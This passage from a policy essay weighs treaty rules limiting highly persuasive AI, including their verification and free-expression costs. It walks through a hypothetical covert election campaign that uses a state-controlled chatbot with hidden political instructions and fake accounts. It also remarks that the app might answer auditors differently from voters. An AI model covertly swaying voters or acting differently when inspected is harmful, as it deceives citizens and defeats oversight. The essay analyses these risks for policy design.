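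Suppose each of two states values mutual restraint at 3 and an unrestrained contest at 2. If one secretly builds a more persuasive AI while the other holds back, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 1. If the other state catches the cheater, the treaty collapses and both get 2. If q is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, on average. Complying is worth 3, so it is the better choice only if q is above 50%. If q is about 10%, the earlier estimate for a secret project with ten staff, cheating would be worth 3.8.

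Some states would value restraint less, because a government that blocks foreign chatbots and controls its own media has less to fear from competition without limits. Others might refuse a limit because they run influence operations. According to *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), such capabilities are of "unique interest" to intelligence agencies, militaries and governments.

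### Free expression and useful persuasion

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", but allows restrictions that are set in law and necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. A defender of a limit could argue that it restricts a tool and leaves everyone free to express any opinion, but a censor could use the same argument to defend a ban on printing presses above a certain speed.

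The objection is stronger for AI because these models seem to persuade mainly by making many checkable claims. A developer whose model scored 17 could therefore probably bring it below 15 by making it tell people less. Removing only the false claims might not lower the score enough, because in the June 2026 contest with human experts, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The limit is meant to protect people's judgement, but it could leave them with less information to base it on.

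In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford considers whether persuasion by facts will start an arms race, in which each side looks for facts that suit it and invents them when it can't find any. Stafford thinks facts would still have value despite some corruption of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the benefit depends on accuracy, which varied widely between models, and on whether people can absorb so many claims at once.

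There is already evidence that AI persuasion can be useful. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Simon suggests that public bodies could use persuasive AI to help people quit smoking. A good tutor also has to persuade, for example when a student is sure that heavy objects fall faster than light ones.

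If negotiators exempted health and education, the exemption would have to cover particular services rather than models, because a model that can argue for a vaccine can also argue for a political candidate. Governments would presumably license those services, and would therefore control the only highly persuasive AI that anyone could legally use. That would be worse for free expression than a limit with no exemptions.

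### Five substitutes for a limit

These objections are weaker against rules that don't ban models based on their scores. The table compares five such rules by what another state could observe.

| Substitute | What another state could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and notify | Whether a notice came before each public release, and whether a repeat test agrees | Models that nobody releases |
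| Threshold that triggers consultation | Whether talks took place and what the other side disclosed | Weak elicitation that keeps a score just below the threshold |
| Ban on training models specifically to persuade | Very little without an insider | Training that takes only a few hours |
| Limits on message speed and length | Reply times and word counts in any public service | How many conversations the service holds at once |
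| Ban on defined uses | Fake accounts, copied messages and changes in a chatbot's answers | Who gave the orders |

Google DeepMind's framework offers a rough template for notification. The company aims to share relevant information with governments if one of its models reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk. A treaty would need to make this a duty and set a deadline.

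Like Karnofsky's tripwire, a consultation threshold could trigger a closer review of a model. Reviewers would ask whether the model persuades with true information, false claims or a new framing of known facts, and whether it favours some points of view. Measurement error matters less than under a ban, because a noisy trial that puts a harmless model over the threshold leads only to a meeting. Developers also have less reason to hide a model's full ability.

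Banning persuasion training would spare general-purpose models that became persuasive by accident. But a company that trains a chatbot to sell insurance is training it to persuade, so the ban would need a list of forbidden purposes. Operators could also avoid the ban by testing several versions of an argument on real users and keeping whichever worked best, which doesn't require changing the model.

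Limits on the speed and length of a model's replies are the easiest to check, because a foreign inspector needs only an account and a stopwatch. They are based on the experiment in which AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its replies were made slower and shorter. But they would also hinder anyone who wanted a long answer about a contract or a diagnosis. If the limits covered only political conversations, someone would have to decide what counts as political. Even with these limits, a model could still hold 100,000 conversations at once.

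A ban on defined uses could prohibit governments from covertly using AI to influence a foreign election while still allowing them to broadcast openly, but a state can breach the ban before anyone notices.

### One campaign under the five rules

Suppose a government wants a friendly candidate to win a foreign election in eight weeks. The target is the country with 10 million voters, and 3 million of them use a chatbot app from a company the sponsoring government controls. The government secretly has the app favour its candidate whenever politics comes up. It also hires a firm to run 1,000 fake accounts that pose as local citizens and hold private conversations using an adapted open model.

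Both methods, or similar ones, have already been used. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Anthropic found that an influence operation had cloned a real activist's account to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran.

If the app changes how 1% of its users vote, it shifts 30,000 votes. On plausible assumptions, the fake accounts would shift fewer. If each account starts 20 conversations a day, together they start 1.12 million in eight weeks. If 5% of people stay for a full conversation and 3% of those change their vote, the accounts shift 1,680 votes.

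Under **test and notify**, the app's maker could have submitted an accurate test result a year earlier. Changing the app's hidden instructions doesn't change the model, so the campaign would not require a new notice unless the treaty also covered political instructions. The sponsor would not report the adapted open model. The target country would at least know roughly how persuasive the app could be and could prepare a public warning like the one Orchinik and Rand tested.

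Leading models already score above the draft rule's 11-point alert threshold, so consultations about the app would probably have started at its release. The targeted country could have used them to ask for advance notice of changes to political instructions. If the treaty allowed 30 days to arrange a meeting, that wait could use up half the time between the start of the campaign and the vote. Evidence of a campaign should therefore trigger talks within days, whatever the model's score.

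A training ban would not apply to the app, because the app needs no new training. The hired firm might have trained a scorer to choose the most persuasive replies, but investigators would probably learn of this only from someone inside the firm.

The fake accounts would stay within a limit on message speed and length even without a treaty, because a supposed citizen who writes 300 words in a second is obviously a machine. The app could also comply easily. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert arguments were already about as short as a single message from a human debater.

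A **use ban** is the only one of the five that clearly prohibits the whole campaign. The target's election authority could audit the app by asking it the same questions every week and recording which candidate each answer favoured. If the share favouring the sponsor's candidate rose from 50% to 55%, comparing about 1,600 answers from before the change with 1,600 from after it would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This would cost far less than a persuasion trial and need no volunteers. However, the audits would have to begin before the campaign, and the app might answer auditors differently from voters.

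The fake accounts would be harder to trace to a government. Anthropic connected a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the content. If the hired firm ran an open model on its own computers, no AI company would have records to search. The ban should therefore make a state responsible for contractors it pays and companies it controls, and require it to answer evidence from another party within days. A guilty government could still deny everything, but the target could publish its audit of the app in time for voters to read it.
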